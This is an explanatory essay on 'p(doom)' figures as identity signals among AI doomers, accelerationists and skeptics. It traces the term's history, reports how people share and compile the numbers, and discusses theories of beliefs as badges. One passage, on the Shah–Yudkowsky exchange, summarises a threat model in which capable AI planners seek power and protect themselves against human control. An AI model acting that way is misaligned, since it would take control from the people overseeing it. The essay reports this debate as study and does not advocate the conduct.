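# P(doom) numbers as identity signals among doomers, accelerationists and skeptics

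## What is p(doom), and which camps have formed around it?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 20%" estimates a one-in-five chance of such a catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so the figure can only be a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* cautions that the word "doom" suggests inevitability, whereas a p(doom) of 20% leaves an 80% chance that no catastrophe happens.

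People often mean different things by p(doom). Most have in mind AI taking over from humanity, but the *List of p(doom) values* that PauseAI, a campaign group, maintains also includes an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI causes. Some speakers are thinking of the next decade and others of the next century or two. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, also separates probabilities that apply only if someone first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do any cognitive task a person can do) or superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. Someone who sees a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, a 40% chance that it then kills everyone, and no other route to extinction can truthfully report a p(doom) of 40% with that condition or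 20% without it.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalists, an internet community that tries to reason carefully and put numbers on its beliefs. Tyler wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". He was writing about doom in general, not AI in particular. His examples were the Doomsday Clock, which had stood near midnight for half a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn attention by giving a probability of 0.5 in the opening pages of *Our Final Century*. Tyler suspected that people who announced great dangers often had plans to save the world, and that their wish to be heroes came before their forecasts.

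By 2010 Tyler was criticizing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had drawn the rationalists together, co-founded it in 2000. Tyler called it a "DOOM-mongering organisation" and advised anyone who wanted to know p(doom) to ask elsewhere. He argued that the institute lived on donations from people who thought it would help prevent the end of the world, so it needed the world to be at risk. He also argued that the people most convinced of a high p(doom) were the most likely to join, so even an honest poll of the staff would produce a high estimate.

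A defender answered that the staff could earn several times as much elsewhere, and that nobody gains status by making a belief that sounds crazy part of their identity for little pay. He thought the critics had a social motive too, because they were racing to establish their "non-cult-victim status". Within about a year of the term's first appearance, each side was explaining the other's estimates by how they benefited the person who gave them. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a forecaster's estimate less weight, but neither side's explanation is evidence about how large the risk is.

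A LessWrong commenter who searched for the phrase found no uses between Tyler's 2010 remark and late 2021, when Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it in one of a series of online conversations that MIRI organised. Nobody seems to know whether Shah coined it independently or picked it up in private conversation. It came into general use in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, began to warn publicly of catastrophe. By then people were using it to describe their own beliefs, with little of Tyler's sarcasm.

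### People worried about AI

The first camp includes anyone who thinks AI catastrophe is a serious prospect, and its members' estimates vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord has given 10%, Bengio 20%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 50%, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, more than 80%, and Yudkowsky more than 95%. PauseAI's list of estimates also includes, near the top, an entry for Russian roulette with ten pulls of the trigger, which carries about an 84% chance of death if the player spins a six-chamber cylinder before each pull.

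A person who puts p(doom) at 10% and a person who puts it at 95% agree on less than the label they share suggests. Both think the danger is large enough to act on. Katja Grace, who studies the question at the research group AI Impacts, could only place her own figure between 10% and 90%, and said that even 10% would be unacceptably high. The two disagree about how the catastrophe would happen and whether ordinary effort could stop it. The clearest record of that disagreement is *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), a log of their exchanges from November 2021. Yudkowsky argues that AI capable of reshaping the world must be good at planning, that training selects for good planning without determining what the plans are for, and that most goals give a planner reason to seek power and protect itself. He concludes that we should expect catastrophe by default.

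Shah accepted a good deal of this, including the claim that highly consequential plans require the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky feared, but he still called himself optimistic by comparison. He thought partial safeguards, such as a system that states plans without carrying them out, might not solve the problem but could raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal. He also thought training might give the system a goal good enough to avoid disaster even without much effort, and he expected people to coordinate, to some degree, on avoiding the riskiest actions. Yudkowsky thought that hoping weak, safe systems could do enough to save the world was like asking for "nonwet water". He believed others were more hopeful because they described future AI so abstractly that they could picture it as powerful when asked about its power and harmless when asked about its safety.

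Views on policy vary too. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the Future of Life Institute published a letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to stop work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at the start, including Bengio and Elon Musk. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI while continuing to build it. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on advanced development, backed by military force. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a compilation on Simon Fraser University's website, reflects these differences by sorting forecasters first by whether they think outside control of AI systems can be enough, and only then by their numbers.

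Many members of this camp come from the rationalists or from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. They call their work "AI safety". Mostly, other people call them "doomers", although Liron Shapira, who runs an interview programme called *Doom Debates*, billed his conversation with the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin as Buterin against an "AI doomer". Others prefer a milder word. One LessWrong commenter calls himself a pessimist about AI and complains that people treat this as a character flaw rather than his considered opinion.

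### Accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible. The best-known form of accelerationism is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that is a jab at effective altruism. A Twitter user under the name Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022 in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing engineer from Canada. According to The New Atlantis, supporters came to include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and some supporters added "e/acc" to their profile names.

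In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds traces the odd doctrine behind the name and the slogan "go faster" to a contested idea of the physicist Jeremy England. By the second law of thermodynamics, energy in a closed system spreads out until it is useless. England proposed that the universe favours forms of matter that speed this up, and that life is one of them. Verdon's followers infer that the purpose of our existence is to use as much energy as possible. They believe this takes ever more powerful intelligence, beginning with capitalism, which Verdon regards as a kind of information technology, and continuing with AGI. Delay, in their view, would leave humanity to die out on one fragile planet. But even if England is right, his physics does not show how people ought to act.

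The catastrophe accelerationists fear is stagnation, and some of them do not regard the outcome doomers fear most as a catastrophe. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who has organised e/acc gatherings, holds that the replacement of biological humans by machines would be evolution and should not be called "extinction". Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, suspects that many in the movement either do not believe in the threat of extinction or do not mind it. People in these two groups could give the same very low p(doom) for quite different reasons.

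Many e/acc supporters ignore the physics behind it. Nick Davidov, who invests in AI companies, told Dodds that e/acc comes down to curing the harms of progress with more progress. When they are being serious, Verdon and a fellow founder who goes by Bayeslord have both said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare and oppose letting fear guide development. For most supporters, belonging to e/acc just means saying that they do. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, looked for allies in the movement and could find no conferences, foundations or membership roll.

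Accelerationists have put more effort into naming their opponents than into describing themselves. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is their word for anyone they consider timid about technology, including staid employees of large companies as well as people who fear extinction. "Doomer" is narrower. Bayeslord has written of "apocalyptoids", and Verdon has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult". Accelerationists sometimes apply these labels before the facts are known. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the entrepreneur Christian Lewis announced within hours that this was a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", and many e/acc supporters read the event the same way. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part, and that the directors' main worry was that Altman was escaping their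 oversight. This account comes from one anonymous source with an interest in the story, but it fits other complaints about Altman that came out afterwards.

Critics of e/acc insult it in return, and one businessman called it a cult. Hendrycks, who is hardly a neutral observer, gives a less abusive explanation. He describes e/acc as a reaction to the moral judgement people feel from effective altruists, and says it lets well-paid researchers who are automating other people's jobs see themselves as heroes.

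### Skeptics

"Skeptic" covers two groups that share little except their distance from the other camps. Members of one have considered the catastrophe scenarios and find them very unlikely. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the probability below 0.01%. The psychologist Gary Marcus starts from the limits of today's technology. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a critical account, associates him with the view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are running into permanent limits, so superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever. This is a forecast about one method, and every new generation of models tests it again. Marcus has also said that he is very skeptical of human extinction, but that an incident that killed one or two per cent of the population does not sound implausible to him. Such an incident might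 well count as "doom" under looser definitions.

The other group objects to the question itself. Its members study or campaign against harms that AI already does, and they think that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those harms. Just after the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, contrasted the summit's conception of safety with system errors that had deprived people of state benefits and mistranslated testimony that had led to refugees losing their asylum claims. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former rationalist, calls the contest between effective altruists and accelerationists a "family dispute". On this view, both sides share a taste for science-fiction scenarios and a zeal for maximising value, and both ignore algorithmic bias, discrimination and the environmental damage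 done by the machines. People in this group often call themselves AI ethicists. They have little reason to state a p(doom), since giving a figure would concede that the question deserves the attention it gets.

The ethicists' complaint depends on whether concern about present harms really competes with concern about extinction. In the past, some doomers did treat present harms as trivial by comparison. Critch and Hendrycks reject that ranking. Critch argues that if a technology endangers society, a representative range of people should be able to refuse it, and that this applies to both current and future systems. If they are right, a doomer could share most of the ethicists' aims.

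### Two claims about the number

Archived forum comments, magazine reporting and the participants' own words are good evidence of who called whom what, and when, but much weaker evidence of how many people hold each position. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance that AI would lead to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years. The median researcher would thus sit awkwardly between LeCun and Ord, and one could fairly object that three camps are too few.

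Even so, a high number now suggests a doomer, a zero suggests an accelerationist, and a tiny number or a refusal to give one suggests a skeptic. From this people draw two further conclusions. The first, crowding out, is that the more listeners can infer from a number about the speaker's group, the less they can infer about how likely the speaker really thinks catastrophe is. The second, hardening, is that displaying the numbers makes the camps more extreme or harder to leave. Either could be true without the other, since people might state numbers only to show membership in camps that never drift further apart, or camps might polarise around numbers that everybody states sincerely. A close match between numbers and camps would not establish crowding out either, because people who expect a catastrophe and people who do not would tend to end up in different groups anyway.

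## Where do people display their numbers, and how common is it?

People mostly share their P(doom) numbers in conversation, on podcasts and on social media, and journalists and volunteers then copy the figures into articles and lists. What we know about the habit comes largely from reporters who asked the question themselves and from people who heard it at parties. We can learn from these accounts what happens when someone asks for a number, but they are much less useful for estimating how often people ask.

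### In conversation

By December 2023, p(doom) was familiar enough in Silicon Valley for the general press to explain it. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, wrote about it in the New York Times on 6 December. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) followed a day later, with a headline about a "morbid question making rounds in tech". Its opening summary defined the term and added that a high p(doom) "means you're a doomer", so readers new to the idea learned the label along with it.

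In *The doom scale*, a column for the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, Nicole Levin, who works for an AI start-up, describes a party in a San Francisco mansion shared by ten people, all in technology and most in AI. Soon after she joined a conversation, somebody asked for her p(doom). She had heard the question many times in nearly a year in Silicon Valley, where people used it to open a conversation, much as they might remark on the weather. The column seems to date from 2025, since she puts OpenAI's valuation at a little over $300 billion.

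One of the group, a product manager whom Levin calls Diana, gave her own number as 35. She said that Kevin, a researcher at one of the big AI companies, was at around 60, but joked that maybe he didn't really believe it, because he had bought a Tesla that week. She then listed famous people's numbers from memory: Elon Musk at 20 to 30, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 50, and Yudkowsky at 95. Her joke suggests that the number is more than a badge, since checking Kevin's figure against his behaviour makes sense only if she took it as a report of what he believed.

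When the question came round to her again, Levin felt she had to answer. She wondered whether "the end" meant the end of humanity, global unemployment or an economic crisis, and said "maybe twenty", mainly because she is an optimist. She called that relatively low, but it is four times the median answer that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, so it must have been low only by the standards of the room. Diana had just recited the local range, so a newcomer who wanted to fit in could have learned it within a minute or two.

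Levin thinks everyone there understood that a person's number doesn't mean much, but elsewhere in the column she infers a lot from it. People with high numbers, she writes, are burning through their money, taking drugs and advising relatives not to save, while people with low numbers look forward to painting and lying on the beach. She also mentions a growing "camp of big numbers". She is clearly inferring a group and a way of life from a probability, although these descriptions are caricatures, and Kevin is the only person with a high number whom she describes individually. Her larger claim is that the numbers steer billions of dollars of investment. To support it, she contrasts OpenAI with Safe Superintelligence, which one of OpenAI's founders started, but she gives no example of an investor who asked for anybody's number.

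At a San Francisco demo night, where developers show new products and hope to attract investors, NPR's Martin Kaste asked a stranger for his p(doom). Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, calls the term a half-joking piece of slang. The stranger, Jonathan Liu, had founded a company whose AI agent swiped through a dating app on the user's behalf, and he didn't need the term explained. He answered "around 50%" with a smile, because "there's nothing we can do about it". Moments earlier he had been hoping for a utopia in which nobody has to work. His number matches Paul Christiano's and makes him a doomer under Business Insider's rule, but his occupation and outlook place him with the people building AI as fast as they can.

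Kaste also visited a student AI safety club at Berkeley and interviewed two members. Neither gave a number on air, though one might expect the habit to be strongest in such a club. One worried that students had stopped thinking for themselves, and the other said only that doom did not seem the most likely outcome.

These conversations may have less to do with identity than they seem to. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, argues that the most common reason for making any prediction is small talk, which he calls a "cognitive snack food", and he compares p(doom) to guessing whether Arsenal will win the Champions League. Other reasons he gives are grabbing attention and building a reputation. If he is right, identity signaling isn't needed to explain much of the p(doom) talk at parties, because people need something to talk about and their industry has given them this topic. But his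 football comparison also allows for identity signaling, perhaps unintentionally, because a forecast about Arsenal can reveal whom the speaker supports.

Knowing the phrase "p(doom)" can mark someone as an insider before they give a figure. Someone in the LessWrong thread *Stop talking about p(doom)* called it a shibboleth, a word that group members use to recognise one another. Liu signalled membership by understanding the question, and an answer of 5% would have signalled it just as well. A party guest who says "20%" shows both that she knows the vocabulary and where she stands among the people who use it, and we can rarely separate the two from a reporter's anecdote.

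These accounts all have the same limits. Levin and Kaste both described people in and around San Francisco, nearly all of whom work on AI. Reporters tend to ask people for their P(doom) because they expect a striking reply, and they don't write columns about parties where the subject never came up.

### On profiles

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can show their affiliation in their display name or short biography. Some accelerationists add "e/acc" to their names, which identifies the movement they support without giving a probability.

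No reporter or researcher seems to have published a collection of profiles that display a p(doom) figure, whether a high one or "p(doom) = 0". Some users very probably do display one, but there is no published evidence yet that a number in the bio is the doomers' counterpart to "e/acc", and a few screenshots are not enough to establish a habit.

The lack of evidence is surprising in one respect, because a number would let people in the worried camp show where they stand without calling themselves "doomers". But those who take the estimates most seriously also tend to care about what event and period they cover, and a bio has little room for either. At least one contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, instead set out all his assumptions in a long essay and asked readers who disagreed to write their own in the same style. These explanations are guesses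 about motive, and without a count it is unclear whether there is a difference to explain.

Numbers in posts are easier to document than numbers in profiles. On 9 September 2026, during a public argument about extinction, the software engineer who founded the website 15.ai posted that his P(doom) was below 1% and had not changed much, and that he did not buy the doomsday "hype". This mostly showed which side of that week's argument he was on. The next day he defined the event as human extinction from AI by 2100 and gave his reason, that humanity would always find ways to intervene, which made his number a forecast that someone could dispute.

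### On shows and in lists

Liron Shapira has built his show *Doom Debates* around the question, which he asks in a recurring segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?", printed with a trademark sign. He interviews two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the AI boom and started a podcast about it in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*. He gives each woman's number its own segment of five to six minutes, and later asks a third participant, Ori. The index lists each segment by the person's name, so viewers can jump straight to the figure. Sophie thinks people will die but AI will not wipe us out, a view that could give a high or a very low number depending on whether mass death counts as doom.

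Some episode titles mention a person's P(doom). An episode about the computer scientist David Duvenaud is titled "Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)", and the title of another, with the streamer Destiny, includes "Raises His P(Doom) At The End". The second example does not fit very well with the idea that the number is a badge of identity, because someone who revises his figure after an hour of argument is treating it as an estimate, even if the host advertises the change as a conversion.

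Shapira has taken a side in the debate, and the same page asks viewers to donate to PauseAI's American branch. He says more than a third of his guests either dispute the exercise or give a figure below 10% or above 90%, and he cites this as part of his defence of asking. His guests all agreed to appear on a programme about doom, so the proportion is not a measure of opinion in the industry.

In May 2026, PauseAI's list of p(doom) values ranked 22 named people alongside four groups, such as machine learning researchers, and five physical hazards. The hazards include Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumps and a shark attack. The comparison makes the figures vivid, but it mixes different quantities, since the shark entry is a risk per year and many of the people never specified a period. The compilers acknowledge this problem.

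The entry for Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, includes a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". So he puts doom at about 40% and places most of his hope in the policy his organisation campaigns for. The page lists the numbers person by person but ends by inviting readers to join "however high your p(doom) is".

The other prominent list is a table in the p(doom) entry of a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia. In autumn 2026 it covered 39 people, with a portrait, number and date for each. Thirteen of them, a third, were at 50% or above, and only four were below 1%. Only six had a stated figure of 5% or less, compared with half of the researchers in the 2023 survey. The table overstates how high people's numbers usually are, because its editors pick famous people who have said something quotable about doom. It also lists Roose, whose articles helped to spread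 the term, at 5 to 15%.

Editors filling in a column headed "P(doom)" sometimes enter numbers for people who never quite gave one. Sam Altman said the risk was big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it was worth researching very carefully. Both are listed as ">0%". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. His entry is based on a 2022 passage in which he said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI taking over below 10% or above 90%, in a scenario where someone develops transformative AI very soon. He was judging which levels of confidence are reasonable, but the range is listed as his own estimate.

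Christiano's 50% lost its detail in a similar way. It was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put extinction and AI takeover, which partly overlap, at about 20% each. The editors explain this in a note, but a reader comparing rows will see 50%.

Some of the table's dates are also wrong. It dates the estimate of Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, to May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the source. Legg gave the estimate in a question-and-answer post on LessWrong in May 2011. Marc Andreessen's estimate of zero is dated June 2024 for the same reason, though its source, *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), appeared in the New Yorker that March. A fifteen-year-old forecast should count for little in a field that has changed this much, but the editors have in effect treated the figure as a personal trait,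 like height or place of birth, whose age hardly matters.

### September 2026

Until 2026 most of the audience for these numbers worked in or near the industry. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company with a post accusing AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the next day. The article also described an online panic as millions of people learned that researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction.

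Outsiders read the figure differently from insiders. Axios explained that within a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety quoting the same odds to passengers before take-off. Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Few seem to have read it as a sign of his intellectual camp. If the term had helped insiders recognize one another, it was becoming less useful for that, since anyone who had followed the news that week now knew it.

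The press then began attaching figures to people much as the lists do. Wright (2026), in the Gizmodo article *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, attacks the numbers below a photograph of Amodei captioned only with his p(doom), 10 to 25%. The linked source for that range is an X post by Shapira, the *Doom Debates* host. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, warns readers about the numbers and mocks the idea that everyone who is anyone in AI has one. But she reports Hubinger's number more accurately than its period, changing "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

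Other people's figures have drifted in the same way.

| Person | Axios, September 2026 | Encyclopedia table, autumn 2026 | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | 10–25% | 10–50%, as Diana recalled it to Levin |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | About 10–30% | 20–30%, as Diana recalled it |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 10–20% all things considered, over 50% on his independent impression | 10% is "not unreasonable", quoted by Harford |

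Some of this variation may be real, since people change their minds and answer different questions on different days. Hinton's two figures in the table answer different questions, because only one takes account of other experts' views. People tend to repeat only a name and a rough magnitude, which is enough to place someone in a camp but not to tell which forecast they made.

### How common is it?

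There appears to be no published figure for the share of AI workers who have given a p(doom) in conversation, or for the number of X profiles that display one. Thousands of researchers have given a probability in surveys, but those anonymous answers don't show how often people share their numbers with others. The view count of Coxon's post doesn't help either, because people who read others' numbers don't necessarily share their own.

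The evidence supports rough bounds on how common P(doom) talk is, but not on how often people put their numbers in their profiles. By 2025, the question was common enough among people who work on AI in San Francisco that a stranger at a demo night recognised it and a newcomer heard it many times in a year. Several dozen public figures have numbers attributed to them. Most of the wider public had probably never heard the term before September 2026. Harford called it "suddenly mainstream" almost three years after Business Insider reported that it was sweeping the tech world.

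Counting the profiles that display a p(doom) number would not be hard. Social scientists already track how people describe themselves politically on Twitter by collecting large numbers of bios, splitting each into phrases and counting those that name an identity. The same method could be used for p(doom), and the main difficulties would be deciding what to search for and whom to include.

The search would have to cover several spellings, since Levin writes "p-doom", Business Insider's headline has "(p)doom", and many people leave out the brackets. It would also have to exclude false matches such as p(doom) Records, the label that the rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard launched in 2024. Somebody would then need to read the matches and separate sincere figures from jokes and from bios that mention the term without giving a number.

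If one X user in 100,000 displayed a number, a random sample of a million accounts would include about ten who did, too few to compare doomers, accelerationists and skeptics. A better sample would come from accounts that have posted about AI risk at least once, whatever they said about it. If 20 of 2,000 such accounts had a number in the bio, the estimated share would be 1%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. If none did, the true share would probably be below 0.15%, because at that share a sample of 2,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including no such profile. Counting "e/acc" tags in the same sample would show whether the two habits are similarly common.

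A single snapshot of bios could not show whether displaying a P(doom) number is becoming more common. Editing a bio replaces the old text, so the researcher would need archived copies, ideally from before and after September 2026. She would also need to follow the same accounts throughout, because a rise might otherwise mean only that people with numbers in their bios had joined the conversation or that people without them had left.

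An experiment could test whether readers treat the number as a badge. A researcher could write four versions of a fictitious profile, identical except that the p(doom) is absent, 0%, 10% or 90%, and show each participant one version at random. Participants would guess the owner's camp and what the owner privately believes about the risk. If the guesses about camp varied sharply between versions while the guesses about belief barely changed, readers would be taking the figure as little more than a badge. If both varied together, readers would be taking it as a sign of both camp and belief.

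## How can one number be both a belief and a badge?

A person's number can be both a belief and a sign of which group she belongs to, because people judge one another by their beliefs. The guests at Levin's party treated one another's numbers as both. Several philosophers and psychologists have theories of how this happens, supported mostly by argument, with examples from religion and American politics. Nobody seems to have tested these theories on p(doom). We can use them to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often it happens.

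### Beliefs that work as signals

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser proposed in *Beliefs as Signals* (2017) that some beliefs exist partly to influence other people. In *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (2021), he again defines a signal as something that evolution, learning or a designer has shaped to communicate information by getting a receiver to notice it, in order to change what the receiver does. He intends the definition to cover the chemicals bacteria release, a peacock's tail and a job applicant's qualifications.

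Funkhouser argues that a belief can act as a badge even though nobody can see it, because we constantly infer other people's beliefs from what they say and do, and then treat those people differently. *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), his essay on a Cardiff University blog, gives the example of an employer who hires a man because the man believes in himself. If people reward a belief, it tends to spread whether or not it is true. Funkhouser compares the mind to the bakeries where his father worked, in which one department made the bread and another persuaded shops to buy it. In this comparison, a true belief is like good bread because it helps its owner get what he wants, while a belief that impresses an audience is like good salesmanship.

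A belief can serve as a badge only if people discuss it, display it, and hold it long enough for others to learn what it indicates. A memory of breakfast or an opinion about the quickest way to work does not qualify. The listener also needs background knowledge. Someone who hears a man deny climate change can guess that he is a Republican only if she knows how American opinion divides. Likewise, people at a San Francisco party can infer a lot about someone who says "my p(doom) is zero", but a person who has never heard of e/acc can infer very little.

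Listeners have good reasons to pay attention. Funkhouser's list includes predicting what other people will do, deciding whom to trust, and working together. A safety researcher might ask a potential collaborator for his p(doom), since someone who says 30% is more likely than someone who says zero to agree to delay a risky experiment. She could rationally use his number to infer which group he belongs to and how he will act.

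On the web page for his book in progress, *The Signaling Mind*, Funkhouser calls beliefs of this kind "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". They affect how people vote, and people need at least some plausible-sounding evidence to sustain them. But a false belief can be a very effective signal. His example is the belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election, which could show loyalty to Donald Trump. In *A tribal mind* (2020), he applies the same reasoning to climate change denial and religious belief. He thinks people hold some of these beliefs mainly because of how they look to the rest of the group.

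Another philosopher, Neil Van Leeuwen, argues in *The Trinity and the Light Switch* that "mundane" beliefs, which do their job by being true, and "groupish" beliefs, which do theirs by being distinctive, are different states of mind. If he is right, a person could be sincere in some sense when she says her P(doom) is 90% without using the figure as a forecast. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* objects to theories that reduce belief to mechanisms such as signaling. People seem to be fairly good at changing at least some of their beliefs when the evidence changes, as Destiny seemed to do on *Doom Debates*.

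Ordinary people may make a distinction like Van Leeuwen's when they interpret others. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that we use one concept of belief to track what people take to be true and another to track their social identity. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, found some support for this in three studies with 1,843 American adults. Participants attributed different kinds of belief depending on whether the belief served to track the truth or to do something social, such as signaling. A listener who hears "90%" may therefore take it as a forecast, a declaration of allegiance, or both, and may misunderstand what the speaker meant.

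### Loyalty and self-protection

In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Daniel Williams hypothesizes that groups often hold beliefs outsiders find absurd because the absurdity helps members show their loyalty. Sharing a belief that everyone in town holds proves nothing about a person's loyalties. But if outsiders laugh at the belief, a person who holds it loses their respect, and she is unlikely to accept that loss unless she cares about the group. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, Williams suggests that such beliefs should therefore be most common among those with the most to gain from acceptance, such as low-status members.

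Both 95% and zero sound absurd to somebody, so either could work as a badge. Plenty of correct scientific claims have also sounded absurd to outsiders, so people's laughter at a number doesn't show whether it is right. Unlike the original shibboleth, a p(doom) is easy for anyone to say. In the Book of Judges, guards at the river Jordan asked travellers to say "shibboleth" and killed those whose accent gave them away as Ephraimites. The philosopher John Wilkins, in his blog post *why do believers believe those silly things*, counts this as a costly signal because the word was arbitrary and hard to fake. Any penalty for stating a p(doom) comes from how other people react.

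Groups in conflict have further reasons to repeat a striking claim. Petersen (2020) argues in *Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and Functions of Falsehood* that conflict between groups has given people motives to spread information that rallies their own side, directs everyone's attention to the same thing, or shows commitment. A high p(doom) could do all three, but only showing commitment requires others to learn something about the speaker.

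Other writers focus on the believer's own thinking. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, says people engage in identity-protective cognition when they weigh evidence in a way that preserves the beliefs that mark their group. He argues that one American's opinion about climate change makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose her friends. Without noticing, she may look harder for flaws in a study that contradicts her side than in one that supports it. Williams argues more generally in *Socially adaptive belief* that people sometimes form beliefs from unconscious expectations of how others will reward or punish them. The process does not feel dishonest to them. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), another essay on the Cardiff blog, he writes that everyone keeps up a "comforting illusion of objectivity".

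Intelligence may not do much to keep identity out of people's beliefs. Williams says in the interview that Americans' party predicts their views on climate change well, while their numeracy and scientific literacy hardly predict them, and that the most intelligent people are the most divided. He thinks this is because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already believe. That should worry doomers and accelerationists, many of whom are very clever. But the same division could arise without anyone protecting an identity. People in different parties read different sources and trust different experts, and those who read the most absorb the most from their own side, so they could end up far apart by reasoning honestly from what they have read.

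Yudkowsky wrote about beliefs as badges long before anyone asked him for his p(doom). *Professing and Cheering*, a 2007 essay, describes a pagan woman on a panel about science and religion who recounted a Norse creation myth at length. He decided that she was cheering for paganism as a fan cheers for a team, not trying to convince the audience or even herself. *Belief as Attire*, from the same year, compares beliefs like hers to clothes that identify a group, and adds that people can wear them with real passion. He reserves the term "proper belief" for a belief that controls what a person expects to happen. A proper belief can still be foolish, as when a mother expects prayer to cure her sick baby.

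His distinction suggests asking anyone with a high number, including members of his own camp, what they expect to see. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 90% should not be counting on a pension in twenty years. If she is, either she hasn't thought about it or she doesn't believe extinction is that likely.

### Sincere, shaded or for show

A number can reveal a speaker's camp whether or not the speaker intends it to. Suppose a student reads the arguments, concludes that her p(doom) is 40%, and joins an AI safety group because of it. Anyone who hears her number can guess her group, but she did not choose the number for that purpose. Biologists would call it a cue. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* gives the example of an injured deer whose limp shows a wolf that the deer will be easy to catch. The deer gains nothing from the limp. If the student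 later puts "40%" in her profile so that like-minded people will find her, she is using it as a signal. The number is still her honest opinion, so knowing why people display a number does not tell us whether they believe it.

A shaded number leans towards the group's view without the speaker realising. For example, a programmer might take a job at a safety organisation because he likes the people, then hear mostly one side of the argument for a year. The p(doom) he gives after that is his sincere estimate, but it has moved towards his colleagues' view.

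It is easy to nudge p(doom) toward a preferred number because people often calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps. If our programmer thinks five things must all go wrong and gives each a 60% chance, given the ones before, his answer is about 8%. If he raises each to 70%, it is about 17%. None of the five changes looks dishonest, but together they more than double his p(doom). In the interview, Williams says people can talk themselves only into beliefs for which they can find plausible reasons, a limit he calls the rationalisation constraint. This limit is loose for p(doom), since respected researchers have argued for nearly every number from almost zero to almost one.

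The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby thought that groups defined by factual claims are especially prone to this. In Edge's *Coalitional Instincts*, he points out that members of a party united by supernatural beliefs can change their minds about economics without looking disloyal, whereas people whose group rests on a scientific proposition look like traitors if they question it. Doomers and accelerationists both build much of their identity on a factual claim about whether AI is likely to destroy us, so we should expect doomers to shade their numbers up somewhat and accelerationists to shade theirs down.

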